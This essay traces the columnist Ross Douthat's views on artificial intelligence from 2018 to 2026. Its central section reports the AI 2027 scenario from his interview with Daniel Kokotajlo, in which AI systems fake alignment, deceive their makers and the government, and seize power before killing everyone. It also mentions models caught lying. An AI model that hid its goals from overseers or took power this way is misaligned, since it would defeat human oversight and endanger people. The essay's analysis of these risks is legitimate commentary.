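# Ross Douthat's views on artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

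## Before May 2025: stagnation, chatbots and doubts about superintelligence

Ross Douthat is an American writer, conservative and Catholic, who has been an opinion columnist at The New York Times since 2009 and hosts its podcast "Interesting Times". He was the youngest person to become an op-ed columnist there. He writes mostly about politics, religion and falling birth rates, and his books include one on Pope Francis, a memoir of his long illness with Lyme disease, and *Believe* (2025), which argues for practicing a religion. He began writing columns about artificial intelligence in earnest in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had already published a book based on the premise that technological progress had mostly stalled. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would overturn that premise.

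A columnist can take such a prospect seriously to very different degrees. He can discuss it as something other people believe, call it a live possibility in his own voice, or say he thinks it likely, preferably with a date. He can also urge readers or governments to act on it. Stronger belief doesn't always bring stronger calls for action, since a person who gives transformative AI a one-in-twenty chance may still want a treaty about it, while another who thinks it certain may see nothing to be done. Douthat often describes what Silicon Valley expects, but those descriptions are weak evidence of his own view. His own predictions and what he asks people to do about them are much better evidence.

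### The stagnation thesis

The economist Tyler Cowen has interviewed Douthat three times for his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, twice before ChatGPT and once after. Near the end of the first interview, *Ross Douthat on Narrative and Religion* (2018), Cowen read out a question about what AI would do to religion. Douthat answered by talking about consciousness. He was very skeptical that a few more doublings of computing power would accidentally produce a recognizable mind, and thought it would take a remarkable breakthrough of a kind he could not guess. That may well be right, but it bears only loosely on transformative AI, because a machine can do a chemist's work without being conscious.

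He was firmer about control, telling Cowen that the challenge of the next 100 to 500 years was for societies to get better at governing their technologies. When an audience member asked about a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, Douthat proposed a modest version, keeping screens away from young children and out of their schools. His wish for political control over machines therefore predates any worry about superintelligence, an AI system better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

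In *The Decadent Society* (2020), Douthat used "decadence" to mean economic stagnation, institutional decay and cultural exhaustion in a rich, technologically advanced society, and he added falling birth rates. He argued that, apart from the internet, the decades since the moon landings had produced little comparable to electricity, cars or antibiotics. Reviewing the book for Econlib, the economist Nikolai Wenzel listed people on Mars, space colonies, a cure for cancer and general artificial intelligence as advances that had not arrived. Wenzel thought the complaint overblown. He allowed that progress might have slowed somewhat, but argued that people are bad at judging the period they live in, and that driverless cars and quantum computers were delayed but still coming.

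Douthat's forecast of continued decadence was conditional. In February 2020, in Conversations with Tyler's *Ross Douthat on Decadence and Dynamism* (2020), he said that escaping decadence would take something unexpected and dramatic, perhaps an invention already close at hand or a religious revival. Without it, he said, if one plotted the course of the United States forward to 2050, "we stay decadent". He put no probability on the invention and did not name AI as the candidate. Still, his default was thirty more years of decadence, and he said he had mostly accepted the investor Peter Thiel's analysis of why technology and growth had slowed.

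He also told Cowen that decadence was a technical label and not necessarily a moral judgment. He could imagine decadence ending in a "transhuman revolution" that remade human beings, but he would not welcome it. He preferred the space program, because it sends people exploring without changing them. This preference bears on his later writing about AI, because a machine that restarted economic growth would refute his account of the age, yet he might dislike the result more than the stagnation.

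### The muse and the magicians

In the first of his three AI columns of early 2023, syndicated in Jordan News as *Will AI be our dutiful assistant or our unstable muse?*, Douthat admitted to being bored. He thought ChatGPT might destroy the college essay and change much office work, but its prose struck him as scrapings from the internet, at best as good as Wikipedia. He agreed with the fiction writers Ted Chiang and Walter Kirn, who saw the chatbot as a machine for intensifying unoriginality. He fitted ChatGPT into his existing theory of decadence, as something that would deepen it.

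Douthat took an interest in "Sydney", the persona that Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, and the Times reporter Kevin Roose had drawn out of Microsoft's experimental Bing chatbot by pushing it to show a personality. Its replies showed megalomania, melancholy and romantic jealousy, but Douthat did not conclude that it was conscious. He borrowed from Cowen the Romantic idea of the daemon, which can be a separate spirit or a hidden force within the self, and proposed that a personalized AI would work as a mirror, reflecting what was already in its users in forms they could not predict. He thought an artist might find that useful, but that a whole civilization could get lost in the mirror, because most people would mistake it for a person and would repeatedly have to wrench themselves away from the belief that they were dealing with another consciousness.

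Cowen was impressed, and wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Ross Douthat on ChatGPT* that he had expected Douthat to be among the first to figure this out. The forecast about companionship has held up well. Douthat barely discussed destruction. He said explicitly that he was imagining a world in which somebody had prevented it, and that he was setting the danger aside without dismissing it.

In *The Return of the Magicians*, Douthat dropped the mirror metaphor and compared building AI to summoning spirits, warning against mistaking apparent obedience for real obedience. Unlike a mirror, a summoned spirit might have purposes of its own, and in folklore it often serves willingly until the summoner learns that it is not serving on his terms. AI researchers call this problem misalignment, a gap between the goals an AI system was meant to have and those it actually pursues. The comparison with magic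 does not establish that any given system is misaligned, but it does illustrate why misalignment is hard to detect, since a system that merely finds compliance useful for now would behave as well as one that shares its makers' goals.

### Sparrows, owls and the limits of prophecy

Douthat made his most careful argument that spring in *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, shortly after Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in large AI experiments. He starts from the fable that opens the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which some sparrows decide to raise an owl to help them. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, suggests they first work out how to tame it, but the others overrule him and fly off to look for an egg.

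Douthat replied that the sparrows at least know what an owl is and can picture its beak and claws. Nobody has met a superintelligence, so those who fear one can offer only uncertain scenarios based on uncertain guesses about what it could do. He granted that this does not make them wrong, and that the uncertainty might even be a reason for more fear. But he argued that people tend to restrain a technology once they know what it does to them, and he admitted that he struggled to understand the specific doom scenarios, or even what "superintelligence" meant.

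Douthat narrowed the matter to a question that needs no theory of consciousness, which was whether a far greater intelligence would find it much easier to predict the future. He said his own record was middling. He had described the forces that produced Donald Trump but kept predicting that Trump would lose the 2016 nomination. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has identified "superforecasters" whose habits of mind make them measurably more accurate than pundits. Early in the Syrian civil war, an average pundit might have given Bashar al-Assad a 40 percent chance of losing power within six months, while the superforecasters said less than 25 percent. They are more accurate over many such questions, but not by enough to give a statesman who followed them a long run of successes.

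Douthat then imagined a wider gap. AI can already tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, for reasons its makers do not understand, and he imagined the same pattern recognition applied to politics, identifying the plot, the month and the conspirators. That would resemble "psychohistory" in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, a science that predicts the fall of a galactic empire. It would also fit a scenario by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a malevolent AI takes over North Korea by giving Kim Jong-un advice that always works. Douthat did not believe AI would gain this ability, because he assumed that the world is too complex to yield that sort of detail and that intelligence of any kind therefore has diminishing returns in prediction.

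There is something to this, and a little arithmetic shows what. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If events of some kind happen with frequency q, and a forecaster gives each of them probability p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Skill reduces the second term but not the first. Suppose rulers in Assad's position fall within six months a quarter of the time. The pundit who says 40 percent averages 0.21, while a forecaster who says exactly 25 percent averages 0.1875, and more skill applied to the same facts won't improve on that.

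The argument is weakest where it assumes that forecasters have "the same facts". A forecaster who has read the plotters' messages can tell the rulers who are about to fall from those who are safe, so the floor on that forecaster's error is much lower. Douthat's example of superhuman foresight requires better information at least as much as better reasoning, and an AI system with access to a country's communications might have that information.

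Three years on, bots have nearly matched professional forecasters in contests on the forecasting site Metaculus. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a margin well within chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for July 2026, though the firm Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores in that comparison dated from 2024.

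Machines matching the best humans would be consistent with either side of the argument. Douthat would expect them to stop improving at about that point, but machines that were going to surpass humans would also have to match them first. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, Alexander quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold a sharper version of Douthat's view. They think human forecasting is already close to the limit set by "irreducible error", and predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Alexander disagrees with them about most things but has found no decisive refutation of this claim. He expects a clear answer within about two years.

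An AI could gain a large advantage even if its predictions could never pass a certain level of accuracy. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believed him, though he judged the best bots and the best humans too close to tell apart. The AI had won through speed and diligence, checking hundreds of markets where a person would manage a few. It had also used up most of the easy money, so the method would not scale forever. But Kim's adviser in the North Korean story would only need to be somewhat better than the other side's advisers, all the time and on every front.

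The larger difficulty is that prediction may be a poor test case. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, accepts Douthat's limit on forecasting almost entirely, comparing most forecasts to guessing next month's weather, but concludes that AI will become wildly superhuman at most other things. Mathematics and programming don't involve comparable uncertainty. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who doubted in 2025 that language models could match skilled human forecasters, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were now close, and that he had changed his mind partly because they had solved important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that builds such systems. In the scenarios Douthat was doubting, superintelligence usually comes from machines that do AI research, and a program can train a better model without being able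 to predict who will win the next war.

Douthat offered prediction as one manageable piece of a problem he found hard to picture, and he called his answer an assumption. He never claimed that a machine unable to foresee coups must be harmless. His argument gives good reason to doubt that AI could be an omniscient adviser, but very little reason to doubt that it could be transformative.

### From Gemini to the bottleneck

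On February 24, 2024, in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, Douthat wrote about Google's new model Gemini. When asked for a German soldier from about 1943, it had drawn African and Asian people in Wehrmacht uniforms. It would produce an argument for having no children but not for having many, and it refused to give a recipe for foie gras but described cannibalism as morally gray. Douthat wrote that conservatives could feel vindicated about Silicon Valley's politics, while more relaxed observers could laugh because users would abandon a search engine that behaved like this.

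Douthat thought the right response depended on where AI was going. If it remained an improved form of search, its politics would be lost in the general dreck. But its builders imagined they were making something nearly godlike, and he thought Gemini became less funny the more seriously one took them. Nobody, he argued, should want "fools and commissars" to hold the power to summon "a demigod or minor demon". He had also compared AI to spirits the previous year, but now he worried more about who was summoning them. In this period, he came closest in this column to calling superintelligence a live possibility, but he did so only conditionally and did not say how seriously he took the builders himself.

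He came closer to saying so on January 16, 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think* (2025). When Cowen asked about Thiel's interest in the Antichrist, Douthat answered that fearing such a figure requires fearing some power not yet fully in evidence. His examples were the "machine-god view of AI" and the return of the old pagan gods disguised as aliens. He called these "things not in evidence to me in the year of our Lord 2025", and so he worried less. He was describing present evidence, which leaves open what might appear by 2030. But he let that evidence reduce his worry, and his pairing of the machine god with returning pagan gods suggests that he did not expect such an AI soon.

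Elsewhere in the conversation he was less settled. He said people would soon be unable to tell a real video from a generated one, "if you're right about the progress of AI", as though rapid progress were Cowen's view and not yet his own. He did not fully believe that machines would write fiction at a human level. In case they did, he was already serializing his fantasy novel, *The Falcon's Children*, online so that it would appear before a flood of machine-written fiction.

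Near the end he mentioned a project about the present as a "bottleneck". It became a long essay, *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive*, in April 2025, the same month Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors released the superintelligence scenario AI 2027. In biology a bottleneck is a period of rapid pressure that few lineages survive. Douthat argued that digital life puts nations, religions, art forms and families through one. In his account, screens first substitute for in-person life, as dating apps do for bars and churches. The substitute is often worse, but it is easier and more addictive, so people stay with it and lose the habits the original required. Finally, ordinary life in ordinary places starts to feel obsolete, and people stop marrying, founding things and having children.

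Douthat brings AI into this account only after describing the whole trajectory without it. He expects it to strengthen every stage by providing artificial companions as substitutes and endless machine-made entertainment as distraction, and by sharpening the sense that humans are superfluous if the technology moves "just a little bit farther" along its current path. In Reason's *Ross Douthat* (2025), an interview recorded on April 29, he explained that his argument doesn't depend on AI making all work obsolete. AI only has to be good at producing addictive video and imitation friends, which it already was.

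That makes the essay robust, and it also shows how little his outlook yet depended on transformative AI. Douthat gives the possibility of catastrophe half a sentence, saying that unless "the true A.I. doomsayers" are right, there will still be nations, families and great books in 2100. The rest of his argument is based on AI roughly as it stood in 2025, adding to the effects of the smartphone. As remedies, he tells readers to have the child, practice the religion, found the school, and learn the language even though there is an app for it. He directs this advice to households and congregations, and asks nothing of the companies building AI or the governments that might regulate them.

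## The May 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo

In May 2025, the month after his bottleneck essay, Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AI to transform the world within about three years. Kokotajlo had trained as a philosopher and worked as a researcher at OpenAI, which he left because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He was now executive director of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On April 3, 2025, he, Scott Alexander and three co-authors had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration in AI progress once AI systems do the research that improves them. Kokotajlo later told Lawfare that the scenario ran to about 50 pages and that at each point the authors had written down what they thought was most likely to happen next.

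Douthat released the interview on May 15 as *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), an episode of "Interesting Times". Kokotajlo began by saying he now thought 2028 more probable than 2027, and Douthat welcomed the extra year of human civilization. Alexander had explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while they were writing, but that he still thought 2027 the most likely single year. The median can fall after the most likely year because AI development could run many years late but only a year or two early. Other members of the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

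### The scenario

Kokotajlo said AI companies are training their systems to work like remote employees, who take a task, browse the web, write and run code, and come back with the job finished. In his account, the systems would become good enough to replace software engineers in early 2027. He thought most other jobs would be safe at that point, to which Douthat added, "For 18 months." Automated coding would speed up AI research, and AI systems would then take over the rest of the research, speeding it up much more. In a year or less, the companies would go from systems not very different from those of 2025 to superintelligence.

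In Kokotajlo's scenario, the economy booms because AI does each job better and more cheaply than the person who held it. Douthat raised the usual reassurance that displaced workers find new jobs and spend their wages on the cheaper goods. Kokotajlo replied that AI could do the new jobs as well. He expected the unemployed to protest and governments to buy them off with handouts.

Governments allow all this mainly because the United States and China are racing. Kokotajlo thought that if one country held its superintelligence back and the other used its own to design weapons and factories, the second would dominate completely after about a year and might be able to shoot down its rival's nuclear missiles. Douthat agreed that the pace of such a race would soon make each side fear a first strike.

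In the scenario, the AI systems are misaligned, and their makers can't tell. Kokotajlo compared them to a call center worker who appears to want to solve your problem but cares more about whatever determines his pay. The leading American company grades its AI researchers on how impressive their results are and adds some honesty training, but it can penalize only the lies it catches. The systems come to care about success and appearing good. In the third quarter of 2027, with AI research fully automated, some staff notice warning signs, and the company has to choose between an easy fix and a thorough one.

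In one ending, the easy fix hides the problem. Smarter successor systems behave perfectly while officials give them more control of the economy and the military. Once the systems have enough hard power to stop pretending, they kill everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down, the systems stay loyal to the companies and governments that run them, and people are rich and almost entirely unemployed.

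Douthat didn't find the second ending especially comforting. He thought it incompatible with representative democracy, since power would pass to a priestly caste of AI experts and a few people in Washington. Kokotajlo thought it could be worse, with power going to whoever commanded the one to three "armies" of superintelligences, which at present would mean a chief executive. He argued that elected institutions could in principle control these armies, much as they control the United States Army.

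They also differed about what purpose people would have. Douthat hoped for something like *Star Trek*, in which people keep mastery over the technology and use it to explore other worlds. This fits his old preference for the space program. Kokotajlo liked the idea of expanding into space but said that the AIs would be doing it, and that people who tried to help with the planning would only mess things up.

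### Douthat's objections

Douthat, who has written about zoning, first objected that a superintelligence with a perfect design for a robot factory would still need land and supply chains, which humans would control. He was pointing to frictions, the legal, political, physical and human obstacles that slow the adoption of a technology after it works. When Kokotajlo asked how much slower things would go, Douthat said he wasn't writing a forecast, but he would bet on five to ten years between "the supermind" working out the best way to build a robot plumber and large numbers of factories producing them.

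Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster. He asked Douthat to imagine the superintelligences telling the president that they could transform the economy in one year without red tape or in ten years with it, while China pressed ahead. In *AI 2027*, the government responds by creating special economic zones with no red tape and helps supply them with money, materials and labor. Kokotajlo cited the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making bombers in a couple of years. He guessed that a superintelligence could convert car factories to robot production in perhaps six months.

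The wartime precedent supports Kokotajlo on politics, since a frightened government can override a zoning board. It supports him less on engineering, because wartime manufacturers were building aircraft that had already flown, while robot plumbers would need parts that nobody yet makes in quantity. But Douthat concedes a great deal even if he wins his bet. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, his range would put mass-produced robot plumbers between 2033 and 2038, which would still be a faster transformation than the Industrial Revolution.

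Douthat also doubted that people would want the robots. He said a robot plumber might never be much better than an ordinary one, and customers might prefer the ordinary one "for all kinds of very human reasons". He thought the same was true in many areas of life and believed it would dramatically slow the uptake of AI. He conceded that the best models might already be better than a human research assistant in some respects, but said he would keep hiring a human because he was stubborn. Such preferences are a good reason to expect some jobs to last after machines can do them. They matter less to the early steps of *AI 2027*, in which an AI company automates its own research and doesn't need households to accept robots.

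Kokotajlo gave the same reply to both kinds of friction. If the robot economy took five years to build instead of one, he asked, but the superintelligences spent all five deceiving the White House and the companies, how would anyone use the extra time to turn things around? This is a strong reply, but physical constraints such as I-beams and transformers matter to it more than he allowed. In his own scenario, the AIs keep pretending until they have hard power. If factories take longer to build, researchers have longer to develop ways of detecting the deception, and people have longer to catch it if they are looking.

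They then discussed hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up. The Times had just reported that the newest models were improving at mathematics while hallucinating more. Douthat said that in his more optimistic moods he took this as a sign that there might be more trade-offs on the way to superintelligence than people thought. Kokotajlo agreed that progress would not be smooth and that most hallucinations were honest mistakes. He was more interested in the minority that he called lies, where there was evidence that the model had known its answer was false. Because these were already happening, he said, companies had a couple of years to solve the problem, and he wanted to know whether they would really solve it or just patch it. He didn't explain why the trade-off Douthat described couldn't seriously limit progress.

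Douthat thought consciousness might matter because a model that cannot examine its own process of producing answers may be unable to notice its errors. He also thought a conscious AI was more likely to form its own view of its "cosmic destiny", and so to wipe people out, than one that was just doing research for research's sake. Kokotajlo distinguished behavior from inner experience. He said future systems would certainly act as if they were conscious, and most philosophers would think they probably were, though this was controversial. He argued that if consciousness helps a mind reflect on its mistakes, training would produce it, because nobody can be very good at hard tasks without that ability.

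This answer is neat, because a kind of consciousness that doesn't affect behavior wouldn't affect the danger either. But it assumes that training can produce whatever the task requires. Douthat, who had doubted in 2018 that more computing power would accidentally produce a mind, noticed this and said the answer depended on a theory in which consciousness simply emerges. Kokotajlo replied that developers train these systems without understanding how they work, and that the systems work anyway.

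Douthat's broadest objection was to the idea that a sufficiently capable intelligence can do nearly anything. He had argued in 2023 that intelligence has diminishing returns in prediction, and he now made a similar argument about power. An AI slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola would be impressive, he said, but it could not control a whole democracy. Kokotajlo completely agreed that one has to ask, case by case, how much real-world power comes from being better than the best humans at a particular thing. He and his co-authors had done this with the bomber factories, for example. Douthat and Kokotajlo disagreed more about how the cases would turn out than about the principle.

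Douthat was most skeptical of the scenario's timeline, but he had not accepted the rest of it. In the edited transcript of the interview, he introduces the point about land by saying he is skeptical "not of the ultimate scenario, per se, but of the timeline". A machine transcript of the audio has only the part about the timeline. Douthat or an editor may have added the rest, or the machine transcript may have dropped it. He went further in his spoken introduction, which the edited version cuts, saying he was "personally skeptical that the danger we're facing is quite this immediate and dire" and suspected that AI's capacities had more limits than the scenario allowed. Later he said he wanted to test the idea of a superintelligence takeover whether it came in 2027 or 2037.

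### Regulation and visible harm

Douthat, who follows the politics of regulation, told Kokotajlo that people are "just really bad at regulating" against dangers they have not yet lived through on a large scale. He said the political system won't act on a speculative danger, however many papers advocates write about it. He concluded that anyone who wants limits on AI should perhaps be rooting for some version of hallucination to cause a disaster. In his scenario, someone puts an AI in charge of an important safety protocol, it makes a mistake, many people die, and the horrified survivors decide to regulate.

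Kokotajlo hesitated to say that he hoped for people to die, and Douthat said that they were only speculating. Kokotajlo then accepted the premise. He said that humanity is much better at regulating against things that have already happened, and that this was part of what made the situation so scary, because with this problem "by the time it's already happened, it's too late".

He did see some use in smaller versions of it. Developers were already catching models in what looked like blatant lies, despite their instructions and the purpose of their training. That gave scientists something to study and a couple of years to look for a lasting fix, though Kokotajlo wished they had more time. He said these lies would not energize the government, because no one was dying and it was just a chatbot lying to a user about some link. "And then they put it in their term paper and get caught," Douthat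 said.

Douthat's rule describes much safety law well, but it has exceptions. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer before most of the predicted skin cancers had occurred. Scientists had already measured a hole over Antarctica, which suggests that a clear early sign can sometimes prompt action without a catastrophe. Waiting for a disaster is risky because a useful one has to be large enough to move politicians, small enough to survive, and similar enough to the real danger to produce the right rules. A fatal mistake by a hospital's AI system might lead to strict reliability tests, which a deceptive AI would pass. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned systems avoid causing visible harm until nobody can stop them.

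Neither man proposed a law in the interview, but the AI Futures Project has since published a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarize it as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment. Such a deal would require governments to act before the harm occurs, which Douthat thinks they don't do. He ended the interview by telling Kokotajlo he would see him "on the front lines of the Butlerian Jihad soon enough", and Kokotajlo said he hoped to be wrong.

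### The newsletter of May 16

The next day, Douthat presented the interview in the Times's Opinion Today newsletter, under the title *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025). He gave three reasons to take the forecast seriously, and they support quite different conclusions.

His first reason was that AI had repeatedly exceeded many observers' expectations, and that aggressive predictions, including one Kokotajlo made in 2021, had been better guides than cautious ones. He wrote that readers shouldn't expect a future exactly like *AI 2027*, but "should absolutely be open to high strangeness, sudden rupture and existential risk". Existential risk is the risk that humanity is wiped out or permanently loses control of its future.

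This is the only one of the three that gives a reason to think the forecast might be true, and it has held up. Clara Collier (2026) reviewed the 2021 essay in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Events since Douthat wrote are a better test. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But a good record of predicting what AI can do is only modest evidence about whether AI systems will deceive their makers and seize power.

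Douthat's second reason was that slower progress would still bring milder versions of the same two problems. AI would make people feel obsolete by taking over their work and imitating their personalities, and systems running amok might cause a great disaster. The point about obsolescence repeats the bottleneck essay, which also did not depend on superintelligence. Douthat gave catastrophe more emphasis here than in that essay, which covered it in half a sentence.

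Douthat's third reason was that many of the people running the AI industry believe in these radical futures. When he pressed Kokotajlo on this in the interview, Kokotajlo said that company leaders had discussed both dictatorship and loss of control for years, and that most of them expected superintelligences to run everything while humans sipped margaritas. Douthat thought some people in the field went further and considered it "speciesist" to care too much about human survival, and Kokotajlo confirmed that such people existed. Douthat says in the newsletter that this reason would stand even if the whole forecast were nonsense, and he allows that a reader may think the beliefs "unwarranted or deluded".

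Douthat endorses being open to the possibility of a sudden break and paying attention to the people trying to bring it about. He doesn't endorse the date, the intelligence explosion or either ending, and he neither gives a probability nor calls for regulation. He notes that Kokotajlo himself expects reality to turn out differently, and Douthat says he is not moving his family to a bunker in Alaska. Still, in January he had listed the machine god among things not in evidence, and had worried less for that reason. By May he was telling readers, in his own voice and without conditions, to be open to existential risk.

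The same day, the Times published an article headlined "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". A blog post from the UCSF NeuroAI Lab, *Radically unpredictable times* (2025), described the interview and the article as "radically contrastive". Another response, the essay *What Will We Do With All That Free Time?* (2025), opens with the interview and considers what people would do once the work was gone. RealClearBooks featured it on May 28. The scenario itself reached many more people, millions according to Rodriguez and Cox, including Vice President JD Vance.

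### The dates since

*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress in its first year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. They had expected the best model to score 85 percent on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5 percent. However, OpenAI's revenue slightly beat their forecast, and most of their qualitative predictions were on pace.

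Kokotajlo's own estimates moved later, then earlier again. At the start of 2026, his median for the full automation of coding was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The large change came on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

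That conclusion depends heavily on METR's estimate, which was wide. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, but not far below. On November 27 Kokotajlo discussed the question with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind for Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027". Erdil gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 a chance of about 20 percent, because he doubts that better software can keep multiplying progress without more chips and data. If Erdil is right, physical limits will slow AI during the research itself, an earlier stage than Douthat supposed.

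Douthat's bet of five to ten years is still open. It starts only when a superintelligence has designed the robot plumber.

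## Interviews with Vance, Thiel and Amodei

Six days after the Kokotajlo episode, Douthat released an interview with Vice President JD Vance. He interviewed Peter Thiel in June 2025 and Dario Amodei in February 2026. Unlike Kokotajlo, these three had some say in what governments and companies would do. Vance was the Trump administration's point person on AI, Thiel co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir and invests in AI, and Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the AI companies that would have to decide whether to slow down.

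Douthat's interviews are weaker evidence of his opinions than his columns are. He told Kokotajlo that change would come more slowly than Kokotajlo expected. He then pointed out to Vance that Vance expected slow change, and explained to Thiel how superintelligence might cure dementia and send rockets to Mars. Treating each question as a belief would make him appear to change his position with each guest. Safer evidence comes from first-person statements of his views and from objections he has also made in print, where he had no guest to provoke.

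### Vance and the pause

Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, shortly after Vance's private audience with the pope. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) raised AI late in the conversation, after immigration and trade. He introduced it through the pope's name, which honors Leo XIII, who worked out a Catholic response to the industrial era. He asked Vance how likely AI was to bring a profound economic revolution while Vance was in office. He also mentioned his previous guest's prophecies of doom and asked how much Vance worried about the downsides, including people's sense of their own obsolescence.

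Vance answered that new technology disrupts jobs but makes workers more productive more often than it replaces them. He said people in the 1970s predicted that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, yet there were now more tellers than when the machines arrived, doing somewhat different work for decent pay. Douthat pointed out that Vance was predicting slow change by the standards of AI forecasters. Vance agreed. He thought truck drivers, too, might sleep more and earn more if they handled the last miles of a delivery instead of staring at a highway for 13 hours.

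The teller example is less reassuring than Vance made it sound. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. But teller jobs have fallen sharply since about 2010, as customers moved to online banking. Automation similarly cuts the driving hours in each delivery, so trucking jobs survive only if freight grows enough to make up for it. The Institute for Family Studies' *J. D. Vance Is Right About the Promise of Autonomous Trucking* (2025), an essay also published in City Journal, welcomed Vance's optimism and cited the company Aurora, which had just opened commercial driverless routes in Texas, though it was keeping a person on board for the time being.

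Vance was much gloomier about everything outside the economy. He said that young men and women were no longer dating, that he had talked to the pope about this, and that dating apps were probably more destructive than people appreciated. He feared that millions of teenagers would grow attached to chatbots designed to hold their attention, and would then be disappointed by people, who have needs of their own. These concerns, which he raised after Douthat asked about effects on a cultural scale, closely resemble those in Douthat's bottleneck essay of the month before. Vance also worried that cybersecurity could soon disappear and that AI could disable communications satellites.

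Vance then volunteered that he had read *AI 2027*, though he hadn't listened to the podcast about it. Douthat's last question on the subject was whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance said, "I don't know." He explained that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI.

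Vance treated a pause as something a government might want, which was notable in an administration committed to beating China. But he doubted it because of the same race that drives *AI 2027* toward disaster, so reading the scenario hadn't given him a way out of that race. Douthat did not ask the natural follow-up question, whether Washington would try to get China to pause as well. He moved on to voters disappointed with the administration.

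Vance also said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership through the changes AI would bring, that the church was, and that he prayed Pope Leo would take this up. A year later Leo devoted his first encyclical to the subject. According to Political Wire (2026), Vance said that what he had read of it "sounds very profound", and that moral principles never change but their application does, because the world changes. NBC News reported that he also said that if humanity got through the AI age successfully, it would be largely because of the moral leadership of the pope and the church. The pope's moral authority could make a pause more popular, but he can't verify whether a Chinese data center has stopped training a model.

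Earlier in the Rome interview, Douthat had proposed that Catholic politicians who disagree with a pope needn't change their policy overnight, but should recognize a "zone of temptation" and take perhaps 10 percent more moral care. He never applied this rule to AI, which would have been a good test of it because Vance was asking the church to lead on AI while his own government raced to develop it.

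In most of his questions to Vance, Douthat attributed the predictions to other people, so the questions don't show that he agreed with them. When he asked about a pause, he assumed only that AI could get out of control in some way worth planning for, which he had already told newsletter readers that month.

### Thiel, stagnation and the Antichrist

Douthat released his interview with Thiel on June 26, 2025, under the title *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*. He began by asking whether the stagnation thesis, which he had largely taken from Thiel, still held. Thiel said it broadly did, and complained that medicine had made almost no progress against dementia in decades.

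Thiel provisionally estimated that AI would matter about as much as the internet had in the late 1990s. He said the internet had added perhaps one percentage point a year to economic growth for 10 to 15 years. Compounded, that makes an economy 10 to 16 percent larger than it would have been, a valuable gain but far less than transformative AI would bring. Thiel wasn't sure AI would be enough to end the stagnation, but he still wanted to press on with it because he saw so little else going on.

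Douthat then put the case for a much larger effect, suggesting that a sufficiently intelligent AI might solve problems in the physical world that people had failed to solve, and that progress in computing would spread to everything else. Thiel doubted that a shortage of intelligence had been holding back progress. He said Silicon Valley was fixated on IQ, but society already had many clever people and didn't know what to do with them. He added that an AI that was clever in a conformist way might not help.

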